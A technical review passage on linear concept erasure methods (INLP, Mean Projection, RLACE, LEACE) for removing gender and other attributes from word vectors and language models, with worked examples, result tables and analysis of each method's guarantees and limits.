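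In the four-person example, the men's average is (0, 2.5) and the women's is (−4, 0.5), so the difference is (4, 2). Deleting this direction moves one man and one woman to (0, 0). The other man is already at (−2, 4), and the other woman moves there. No classifier can now tell men from women, but the two men still have different vectors. INLP needed two rounds on the same data and left no information in the vectors. The example is unusually favourable because the women's vectors are a shifted copy of the men's. Real groups also differ in shape, so nonlinear attackers can still recover some information about gender.

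*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can predict an attribute from a set of vectors no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same mean. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows that INLP can delete more than it needs to. Let the rows of X be the vectors and y the list of labels, with +1 for men and −1 for women. If the classifier is a linear regression, INLP first deletes the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but deleting Xᵀy alone would make the vectors useless for the regression. With equal numbers of men and women, Xᵀy points along the difference of means. Deleting the direction that best predicts gender is therefore generally not the most effective way to prevent prediction.

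Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiment with both methods. One mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The table compares the single projection with all 35 rounds of INLP. A WEAT score of zero means no difference between men's and women's names.

| Measure | Original | INLP | Mean Projection |
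|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network's accuracy | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words | – | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of 22 first names | – | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT, mathematics and art | 0.584 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
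| WEAT, science and art | 0.467 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

Mean Projection protected gender about as well as INLP and changed the vectors much less. After INLP, the nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "john" from "james" to "deere". After Mean Projection, "richard" and "james" were still the nearest neighbours.

The results on the biographies are less clear. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used one mean projection for each profession, so they deleted up to 28 directions rather than one. With FastText, this gave higher accuracy than INLP (75.6% against 73.6%) and a slightly smaller TPR gap (0.092 against 0.103). With BERT, accuracy was similar (75.2% against 74.7%), but INLP had the smaller gap (0.065 against 0.087). They report a gap of 0.153 for unmodified BERT, but their percentage reductions imply about 0.182, so only the comparison between the two methods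 is reliable. They also report a gap of 0.001 for word counts after Mean Projection, which is so far below every other result that it needs replication.

Averages are sensitive to outliers. Suppose that after the projection nine men are at 1, a tenth is at −9, and ten women are at 0. Both averages are zero, but a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 labels 19 of the 20 people correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because its loss penalises a confident error on the tenth man so heavily that a constant guess minimises it. The theorem in *LEACE* covers losses of this kind, not the number of errors.

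Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that uses a multidimensional median, which is less sensitive to outliers. They prove that any linear classifier must make a minimum number of errors after one projection, but for 7,500 words of each gender in 300 dimensions, that minimum is only 25. They also prove that for some data sets, no single projection can force more than about this minimum. Mean Projection's near-chance result on real word vectors is therefore an empirical finding, and anyone who uses the method on other data needs to test it again.

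### What the later rounds remove

INLP still looks better in the table on SimLex-999 and on two of the three WEAT tests. Its better agreement with human ratings on SimLex seems to come from shrinking the space, not from removing gender. To test whether INLP's later rounds remove subtler forms of gender bias, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced them with projections along random directions. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average SimLex correlation of 0.478 over 500 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's 0.489. Even 35 random projections with no attempt to remove gender raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.447. In INLP itself, most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when linear classifiers could hardly predict gender any more. The random directions were not entirely arbitrary, since the researchers favoured those along which the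 vectors vary most.

The WEAT results are similar, except that random projections alone mostly increased the scores, so removing gender first did matter. After a mean projection, random projections lowered the average score for career and family to INLP's level and the average score for science and art to close to zero. The average for mathematics and art stayed slightly above INLP's.

The side effects matter most when researchers use INLP to test what a model relies on, by deleting a kind of information and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, did this with BERT and grammatical labels. To remove 41 kinds of syntactic relation, INLP used 779 projections, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections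 lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop is no evidence that BERT needs syntax. Random projections did more damage than INLP for two of the three sets of labels. For the syntactic relations, Mean Projection used 41 projections and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random ones, which does suggest that BERT uses syntax. Removing gender with two values takes far fewer projections, but 300 rounds on biographies carry some of the same risk.

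Studies of other attributes in newer models also suggest that INLP uses its directions inefficiently. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tried to erase seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from the vectors of three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Linear classifiers newly trained to detect the traits averaged 89.3% accuracy on the original vectors, 66.9% after INLP had removed 20 directions, and 66.3% after the LEACE method had removed one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a larger difference for information about whether a model's answer is correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance) was still between 0.58 and 0.75 in five models. Deleting one direction with the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept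 Erasure* lowered it to between 0.48 and 0.51.

A single INLP round is sometimes enough. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and often favour long ones. In one model, a linear classifier separated the examples of length bias with an AUC of 0.996 before the first round and 0.509 after it.

Others defend using several rounds. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies INLP to models that combine images and text, and argues that sensitive information occupies several correlated directions, so deleting one doesn't remove all of it. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise concluded from their experiments that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors. But the number of rounds depends partly on how the classifiers choose their directions. Even if each of 300 coordinates is slightly higher for men,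 the difference between the male and female averages is a single vector that one projection can delete.

Matching the averages within each profession as well requires removing more directions, because the difference between men and women may point a different way among surgeons than among nurses. Groups with equal averages can still have differently shaped distributions, but further linear rounds are a poor way to remove that difference. The small neural network recovered gender slightly more accurately after 35 rounds of INLP than after one mean projection.

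## Null-space projection during text generation in GPT-2

A static word vector never changes, so it needs only one projection, but a text generator computes a new context vector for every word. Liang and colleagues therefore apply the projection at each step of generation, which they call autoregressive INLP, or A-INLP. The method works on GPT-2 without retraining and slows generation only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.21 seconds for a sentence of about 25 tokens.

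### Projecting the context vector

Standard INLP first trains gender classifiers on GPT-2's context vectors over eighty rounds, producing a single matrix P. During generation, the score of a word w changes from e(w)·f(c) to e(w)·Pf(c), and the softmax turns the new scores into probabilities p̂(w | c).

Changing "she" to "he" now shifts the log-odds of "doctor" against "nurse" by

(e(doctor) − e(nurse)) · P(f(c₁) − f(c₂)).

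If P guards gender linearly, the projected vectors of male and female contexts have the same average, and this shift is zero on average. For a single pair of prompts it can still be 0.7, as long as other pairs offset it. The guarantee therefore applies to a collection of contexts, not to the sentence a particular user sees.

Applying the full projection also damages the text. The classifiers have three classes, so each round can remove up to three directions, and 80 rounds can remove up to 240 of the 768. Liang and colleagues add that GPT-2 gives different words similar scores, so a small change in the context vector can make rare and irrelevant words likely.

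### Mixing the two distributions

A-INLP limits the damage by averaging the projected distribution p̂ with GPT-2's original distribution p*:

p(w | c) = α p̂(w | c) + (1 − α) p*(w | c).

With α = 0 the model is the original GPT-2, and with α = 1 it uses only the projected scores. Users can fix α in advance or let the method compute it at each step from the words that GPT-2 is likely to write next.

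The second option requires a list of bias-sensitive tokens. Liang and colleagues take the ten word pairs used for hard debiasing, find the main directions along which their GloVe vectors differ, and select the 500 tokens with the largest components along those directions. The male tokens include "captain", "president" and "football", and the female ones include "midwife", "diva" and "pregnant". GPT-2's own word vectors produced a worse list, in which "the", "in" and "of" were classed as male. But GloVe has no vectors for many of the word fragments in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the list can omit fragments that are bias-sensitive.

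At each step, let V′ be the bias-sensitive tokens among GPT-2's most likely next tokens, and let q(w) be the strength of a token's gender component, from 0 to 1. Then

α = Σ p*(w | c) q(w) / Σ p*(w | c),

where both sums run over V′. Suppose that after "She worked as a", the sensitive candidates are "nurse", with probability 0.30 and q = 0.5, and "waitress", with probability 0.10 and q = 0.9. Then α = (0.15 + 0.09)/0.40 = 0.6. The table continues the example with invented probabilities, a projection that works perfectly and the same α for both prompts.

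| Word and prompt | Original | Projected | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" after "She worked as a" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.204 |
| "nurse" after "He worked as a" | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.100 |
| "doctor" after "She worked as a" | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.098 |
| "doctor" after "He worked as a" | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.174 |

The difference for "doctor" shrinks from 0.19 to 0.076, exactly 40% of its original size, because a share 1 − α of the output still comes from the original model. In practice, the two prompts have different candidates and can receive different values of α. If α were 0.3 after "He worked as a", the probability of "doctor" would be 0.207 and the difference would be 0.109.

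Liang and colleagues intend α to be large when many of the likely next words are sensitive. The formula doesn't quite do this, since it averages only over the sensitive candidates. If "waitress" were the only sensitive candidate, with a probability of 0.001, α would still be 0.9.

### What the gender classifier learned

The quality of P depends on how well its classifiers recognise gender. Liang and colleagues compared three sets of training data. The first contained only templates such as "The woman worked as". The second added natural sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken video reviews. The third added sentence fragments, since a generator always works from an unfinished text. Guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time.

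| Training data | Accuracy on templates | On natural contexts | On fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 91.4% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| Templates and natural contexts | 87.8% | 61.2% | 60.4% |
| All three | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |

A classifier trained on templates mostly learns how gender appears in templates. A projection built from it would work best on the kind of prompt researchers use in tests and less well on ordinary text. Training on broader data helps, but the classifier still misclassifies more than a third of natural contexts.

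Natural contexts may contain less gender information to remove, or the classifier may have missed some of it, in which case P leaves that part in place. The second explanation is plausible because the training set had only 2,940 contexts for vectors with 768 coordinates. After the last round, accuracy was about 33%, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the vectors no longer contain distinguishable information about gender. This conclusion is too strong, because the result covers only linear classifiers trained on this kind of data, and accuracy was only 63.7% before any projection, so it could not drop much.

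The labels are also a problem, because a natural context counts as male or female according to its bias-sensitive tokens, which include "football". As with word vectors, the classifier can therefore confuse gender with topic, and the projection then deletes information that GPT-2 needs to continue a sentence about a football match. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make gender the only difference between the classes. In their tests, more rounds of projection reduced bias further but made GPT-2 worse at predicting words.

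### Effects on the generated text

Liang and colleagues measured global bias by comparing how often a classifier judged continuations about men and about women to show negative regard. For prompts about how other people see someone, the difference fell from 0.160 to 0.003. For prompts about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, but the difference in positive regard rose from 0.004 to 0.012.

The human ratings cover only religion. Five people rated sentences about Jews, Christians and Muslims for fairness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fairness rose very slightly, from 3.93 to 4.00, and average clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The average difference in fairness between sentences about different religions fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

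Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) got less favourable results when they independently compared A-INLP with their own method in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. The gender difference in regard hardly changed, from 3.74 to 3.61 on their scale, although the difference in sentiment fell from 2.84 to 1.77. The distance between the next-word distributions for male and female prompts, which the projection should reduce most directly, rose slightly from 15.24 to 16.16. Three people rated the output less biased than GPT-2's (3.04 against 3.60 out of 5) but far less fluent (2.03 against 4.03).

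Yang and colleagues also took 175 prompts containing gender words from a collection used to test for toxic language, and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. With the projection, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 24.6 to 87.0. The difference in perplexity between male and female prompts rose from 5.5 to 25.1, so the method treated the two groups less equally by this measure. The researchers suspect that the projection did not generalise to the new prompts, and the classifier's poor accuracy on natural contexts supports this. Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully, but such a large loss of fluency is hard to explain by tuning alone.

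### How generated words bring gender back

The projection P changes only the vector GPT-2 uses to score the next word. The pronoun stays in the context, and GPT-2 adds each new word to that context. If the first generated word still depends a little on gender, later words can depend on gender through it.

Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.20 after "She worked as a" and 0.10 after "He worked as a", and the projection works perfectly from then on, so the pronoun has no further effect. If the model describes the person as "caring" in 50% of texts about nurses and 10% of other texts, "caring" appears in 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 18% of texts about women and 14% of texts about men. The texts differ by gender even though the step that produced "caring" had no local bias.

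If the two distributions were identical at every step, for every possible beginning of the text, the complete texts would be equally distributed too. Any remaining differences add up. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions for the two prompts, and w₁, …, w_T for the generated words,

D(w₁, …, w_T) = Σₜ E[D(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)].

A divergence of 0.01 per word is almost undetectable, since a reader guessing the prompt from one word would typically have odds of only 1.01 to 1. Over 30 words, the divergence adds up to 0.3 and the odds rise to 1.35 to 1.

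Fluent text also has to mention gender sometimes. One example Liang and colleagues chose to illustrate their success begins "The woman was regarded as a saint by her Catholic community". The word "her" adds a second mention of gender to the context, and the projection has to remove this information again at every later step.

The same mechanism can also help. Liang and colleagues found that after they corrected the first bias-sensitive word, the rest of the text was noticeably less biased even without further projection. In one example, GPT-2 completed "The muslim earned money by" with butchering neighbours, while the corrected version completed it with marrying a rich inhabitant. They give only a few examples, all about religion, and no count, so it is unclear how often one early correction is enough.

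### Projecting the input vectors instead

A generated word returns to the network through its input vector, so projecting the input vectors would remove gender at that point. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tried this on a small recurrent language model. They had trained the model on 90 million words of Wikipedia, saving copies during training to see how gender bias develops.

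During training, gender information became concentrated in a single coordinate of the input vectors. By the end, a linear classifier could tell male from female words with about 90% accuracy using that coordinate alone, compared with about 93% using the whole vector. The researchers then applied up to ten rounds of INLP. They measured bias by comparing the model's final vector for a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with its vectors for the same sentence about a man and about a woman.

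In the fully trained model, three projections removed most of this bias with little effect on perplexity, but the model got noticeably worse from the fourth projection on. INLP was less effective on a copy saved after one pass through the training data, when gender was spread over more coordinates. This suggests that the damage depends on how many coordinates a model uses to store gender. GPT-2's context vectors needed many more rounds of projection.

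The average also hid a difference between male and female bias. The first projection sharply reduced the female bias of words such as "nurse" in the input vectors but increased the male bias of words such as "engineer". In the sentence vectors, it reduced male bias more than female bias, and van der Wal and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this. Stopping after one projection could therefore increase bias for one group while the overall score improved. The sentence test compares internal vectors, so it does not show whether the generated text became fairer.

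### Less stereotyped or just worse at predicting words?

Most tests of INLP on language models use StereoSet, a collection of sentences that each have three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the completions are "soft" (stereotypical), "determined" (anti-stereotypical) and "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model gives the stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is ideal. The language-modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a sensible completion a higher probability than the meaningless one.

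Liang and colleagues obtained their best result for religion, where A-INLP lowered the stereotype score from 58.0% to 50.0% and the language-modelling score stayed at 88.5%. Full projection without mixing did nearly as well, with a stereotype score of 50.2% and a language-modelling score of 86.6%. For gender, A-INLP lowered the stereotype score only from 62.7% to 60.6%, and the language-modelling score fell from 93.3% to 91.7%.

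*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested plain INLP on GPT-2, with classifiers trained on Wikipedia sentences. The stereotype score fell from 62.7% to 60.2% for gender but rose from 63.3% to 64.0% for religion, so plain INLP did not reproduce the near-perfect result for religion.

Meade and colleagues also point out that a model that chose completions at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so a debiasing method can appear to work by making the model worse. In their own results for gender, GPT-2's stereotype score fell from 62.7% to 60.2%. For random choices to explain this drop, about a fifth of the model's choices would have had to become random, which would have lowered its language-modelling score from 91.0% to about 83%. The language-modelling score instead rose to 91.6%.

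But GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 42.5, so it had become clearly worse at predicting real text. The language-modelling score did not reflect this because unrelated words such as "fish" are easy to reject. If the model has lost finer distinctions, it may be less able to choose between "soft" and "determined", which would also move its stereotype score towards 50%. Deleting the same number of random directions, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did with word vectors, would show how much of the improvement comes from this damage.

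Two later studies included projection methods in comparisons on newer models. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested INLP on GPT-2 medium and three open models from 2024. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) tested INLP, LEACE and RLACE, the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, on the small GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The table's first four rows come from *BiasEdit* and the rest from *GRADIEND*. Each cell gives the score for gender before and after projection.

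| Model and method | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, INLP | 65.6%, 63.2% | 93.4%, 88.2% |
| Gemma 2B, INLP | 69.3%, 52.2% | 94.6%, 82.1% |
| Mistral 7B, INLP | 70.2%, 69.2% | 93.6%, 94.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, INLP | 72.3%, 68.2% | 95.8%, 94.4% |
| GPT-2, INLP | 62.6%, 60.4% | 91.0%, 91.3% |
| GPT-2, RLACE | 62.6%, 53.5% | 91.0%, 75.7% |
| GPT-2, LEACE | 62.6%, 61.2% | 91.0%, 91.0% |
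| Llama 3.2 3B, INLP | 69.4%, 66.6% | 92.4%, 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RLACE | 69.4%, 69.7% | 92.4%, 92.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LEACE | 69.4%, 69.5% | 92.4%, 92.5% |

Both large improvements came with much weaker language modelling. After INLP, Gemma gave the meaningless completion a higher probability than a sensible one in 18% of comparisons, up from 5%. With RLACE, the figure for GPT-2 rose from 9% to 24%. Where the language-modelling score did not drop much, the stereotype score fell by at most about four points. The weight-editing method that Xu and colleagues propose also had this drawback. It brought Llama 3 8B's stereotype score to 49.2% but lowered the model's language-modelling score by 13.4 points.

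The small improvements may still be real. Drechsel and Herbold ranked the methods across seven models by results on StereoSet and on a test of associations in the vectors, and INLP ranked above every other method used on its own for gender. However, its gains on individual models are close to each score's margin of error, which is nearly two points either way. INLP also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 54.5% to 49.6%, a loss that the language-modelling score again hardly reflected.

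StereoSet also scores sentences written by people, so the model's own output is never part of its context. A good stereotype score is therefore weak evidence about the differences that build up over a longer text.

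## Linear erasure in closed form and the limits of its guarantee

INLP deletes the direction its latest classifier used, so it can need dozens of rounds. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues instead train the classifier and the projection against each other. Their method, RLACE, is a form of adversarial training, but it hides gender only by deleting k chosen directions from finished vectors, without retraining the encoder.

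### An adversary against a projection

Let 𝒫ₖ be the set of projections that delete k directions. The classifier has weights θ, and ℓ is its loss on a vector x with gender z. RLACE looks for

min_θ max_{P ∈ 𝒫ₖ} Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

INLP first trains a linear classifier, then removes the direction given by the classifier's weights from the representations. RLACE trains the classifier and the projection against each other, so it chooses the direction whose removal most increases the classifier's loss even after the classifier has adapted to the removal.

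Gradient descent cannot search 𝒫ₖ directly, because a small step away from a projection usually gives a matrix that is not a projection. Averaging a projection that deletes the first coordinate with one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both. This matrix is not a projection, because applying it a second time halves them again. RLACE allows such averages during training. It alternates between a gradient step for the classifier, a gradient step for the matrix, and a move back to the nearest permitted matrix.

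A linear classifier could distinguish male-biased from female-biased words by their GloVe vectors with 100% accuracy. Deleting a single RLACE direction reduced its accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reduced accuracy that far after deleting 20 directions. Two nonlinear classifiers still scored above 90%.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the biographies from *Bias in Bios* for a direct comparison with gradient reversal. They ran BERT both without further training (frozen) and after fine-tuning on professions, and they fine-tuned other copies against a gender adversary. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

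| Model | New classifier's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on professions | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Frozen, 1 RLACE direction deleted | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Frozen, 100 INLP directions deleted | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 RLACE direction deleted | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned against a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
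| Fine-tuned against a neural network | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

Both adversaries performed close to chance by the end of training, but new classifiers predicted gender almost perfectly. This is a far worse failure than Elazar and Goldberg found, though gradient reversal was only a baseline here and might have done better with more tuning.

The TPR gap in the fine-tuned model also depended little on how well a linear classifier could predict gender. RLACE reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.9% to about chance, but the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, less than its variation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two measures is not clear-cut.

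### Why equal means guard an attribute

RLACE has to search for the direction to remove. *LEACE* shows that this direction can be computed directly when the goal is to guard against linear classifiers, because an attribute is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean vector.

One half of the proof needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. The logistic loss is convex. If a classifier gives two men the scores −1 and 3, where higher means "male", its losses are 1.31 and 0.05, with an average of 0.68. Giving both men the average score, 1, would reduce the average loss to 0.31.

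Write p_z for the share of group z, μ_z for its mean vector and μ for the mean of everyone. A linear classifier gives x the score b + w·x. Its expected loss is

Σ_z p_z E[ℓ(b + w·x, z) | z]
≥ Σ_z p_z ℓ(b + w·μ_z, z)
= Σ_z p_z ℓ(b + w·μ, z).

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality applied within each group, and the equality holds because the group means are the same. The last line is the loss of a classifier that gives everyone the same score, b + w·μ. So no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

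For the other half, start from the best constant guess, which gives everyone the probability p of being male, where p is the share of men. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w at that point is

p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men).

If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, so a small step against it gives a linear classifier with a lower loss. The paper proves the same for any number of groups.

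When the means are equal, every coordinate also has zero covariance with gender, and any linear score, such as the log-odds of "doctor" against "nurse", has the same average for men and women. Mean Projection also makes the means equal, so it has the same guarantee, although Haghighatkhah and colleagues did not prove this.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. With Σ_xx for the covariance matrix of the vectors and Σ_xz for their covariance with the attribute, the formula is

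r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of Σ_xx. W⁺ reverses it, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz.

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) for men and (−0.5, −0.5) for women, so the difference is (1, 1). The vector (4, 1) then goes through three steps:

1. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all directions have equal variance. The vector becomes (2, 1) and the difference of means becomes (0.5, 1).
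2. Projecting deletes the component along (0.5, 1), which is (0.8, 1.6). This leaves (1.2, −0.6).
3. Unwhitening multiplies the coordinates by 2 and 1 again, giving (2.4, −0.6).

Mean Projection moves the same vector to (1.5, −1.5). Both methods shift it along (1, 1), LEACE by 1.6 in each coordinate and Mean Projection by 2.5. Over all vectors, the average squared distance that a vector moves is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for Mean Projection.

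The reason becomes visible when the formula is written out for two groups. With δ for the difference of means and Σ for Σ_xx,

r(x) = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ.

A linear regression would use the direction Σ⁻¹δ to predict gender, so INLP would delete that direction first. LEACE uses it only to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts along δ. This measurement gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to gender. The resulting map is still a projection, since applying it a second time changes nothing, but it is oblique.

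The smaller shift may not matter if a classifier is retrained on the changed vectors. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that all projections deleting the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the new classifier adapts to the changed vectors. A language model's final layer is normally not retrained, so the choice of projection does matter there.

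They tested this on Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score ("plumber" is stereotypically male) and a factual score ("waitress" is female by definition). They erased the stereotype score from the last layer's vectors, then estimated how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word, where a factor of 1 means no effect. SAL is an orthogonal projection that does the same job as Mean Projection for scores with more than two values.

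| Model and projection | Factor for stereotype | Factor for factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |

The theory predicts this change in behaviour, because the log-odds of "he" against "she" are linear in the last vector. LEACE removed the effect of stereotypes about as well as SAL and kept more of the effect of factual gender, but on Llama 3 it still lost more than half of the latter. The experiment covers one choice between two pronouns, not the rest of the text.

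### Gender in BERT after LEACE

*LEACE* repeats the biography experiment with frozen BERT. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. RLACE came close to this result, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster. An INLP edit of similar size did not reduce accuracy to chance.

Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

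Those figures come from the original profession classifier. Retraining it on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, so the reduction in the gap shrank from 58% to 20%, even though gender was guarded as well as before. The means are equal over all biographies but not within each profession, and a retrained classifier can use that difference.

### What a convex loss does not measure

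"No better than a constant guess" is a statement about loss, and the group can still be identifiable when it holds. Suppose there is one coordinate, with group 0 taking the values −1 and 1 and group 1 the values −3 and 3, all equally likely. Both means are zero, so the group is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing, yet the rule |x| > 2 identifies the group perfectly.

That rule is nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover it. But the linear rule x > 2 is still right 75% of the time. It labels 3 as group 1 and both −1 and 1 as group 0, and mislabels only −3.

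As in the earlier example with one outlying man, the theorem survives because the logistic loss punishes the one error so heavily. Take the classifier with the score x − 2:

| x | True group | Score for group 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −5 | 5.01 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

The average loss is 1.42, about twice the 0.69 of a constant guess, so training would push the weight on x back to zero and leave a classifier that is right half the time. The linear attackers usually used for testing, logistic regression and support vector machines, both minimise convex losses, so neither would be likely to find the 75% rule. An attacker that tries different thresholds and counts errors would find it at once.

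Loss can also understate what a classifier has learned. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct gender a probability just above one half. If that probability is 51%, the loss is 0.673, almost the same as for guessing, but the accuracy is 100%. An attacker free to increase the classifier's weights would soon lower the loss, but strong regularisation might prevent this, so a tester should look at accuracy as well.

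### From the fitted sample to new texts

The theorem is about the mean vectors of a whole population of texts, but LEACE can only use means estimated from a sample. It makes the means for each gender exactly equal on that sample, so a linear attacker trained on the same texts will find no gender information, even though the vectors of other texts may still contain some.

A rough estimate of the problem's size assumes that the vectors for men and women are normally distributed with the same covariance. If the fit uses n texts of each gender and the vectors have d coordinates, the error in the estimated means leaves the true group means about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. For BERT's 768 coordinates and 1,000 texts of each gender, that is 1.24 standard deviations. A linear attacker with plenty of new data could then reach about 73% accuracy, compared with about 52% if the fit used 100,000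 texts of each gender.

Razdan and Balamurugan compared LEACE with INLP using separate sets of 120 examples to fit the projection, 40 to train the attacker and 40 to test it. That is the right design, but 120 examples are very few for a language model's vectors, so sampling error alone could let a new attacker score above chance.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the vectors change. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) trains an encoder meant to transmit data without a private attribute. If the projection stays fixed while the encoder keeps learning, the encoder can start to represent the attribute in directions that the projection does not remove. The paper therefore refits LEACE every five epochs. Someone who fine-tunes a language model after erasing gender would face the same problem.

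### How later layers rebuild gender

A model can apply the rule |x| > 2 itself. The layers of a neural network contain units that compute max(0, s) or something similar for a linear score s. Two of them are enough here:

max(0, x − 2) + max(0, −x − 2)

This equals 0 for −1 and 1, and it equals 1 for −3 and 3. A linear classifier can therefore read the group again after one layer, even though the guarantee for the earlier layer still holds. If someone erases gender only from the last token's vector, the next layer of a language model can also retrieve it from earlier words such as "she".

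*LEACE* responds with concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer and edit them.
2. Run the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE projection to the result, edit it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that all later layers receive, so projections fitted separately to the original model could fail on the edited one. INLP is unsuitable because deleting dozens of directions at every layer would make the output incoherent.

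The researchers tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than on gender. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on part-of-speech information. But Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 obtained from word frequencies alone. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that, so scrubbing must have done other damage too.

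For gender, the most detailed test comes from speech recognition. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) erased the speaker's gender from two models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and trained linear classifiers to predict it from each layer's input and output. The classifiers were close to chance on the input, as expected, but in the early layers they recovered gender almost entirely from the output, so a single layer was enough to undo most of the erasure.

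A nonlinear attacker could still recover some gender information from the edited input, especially in the early layers, and the layer's own capacity probably accounts for the rest of what it rebuilt. The last two layers could not rebuild gender at all. By then, the models encoded it mostly at the start and end of a recording and had removed it from the middle, apparently to make room for linguistic content.

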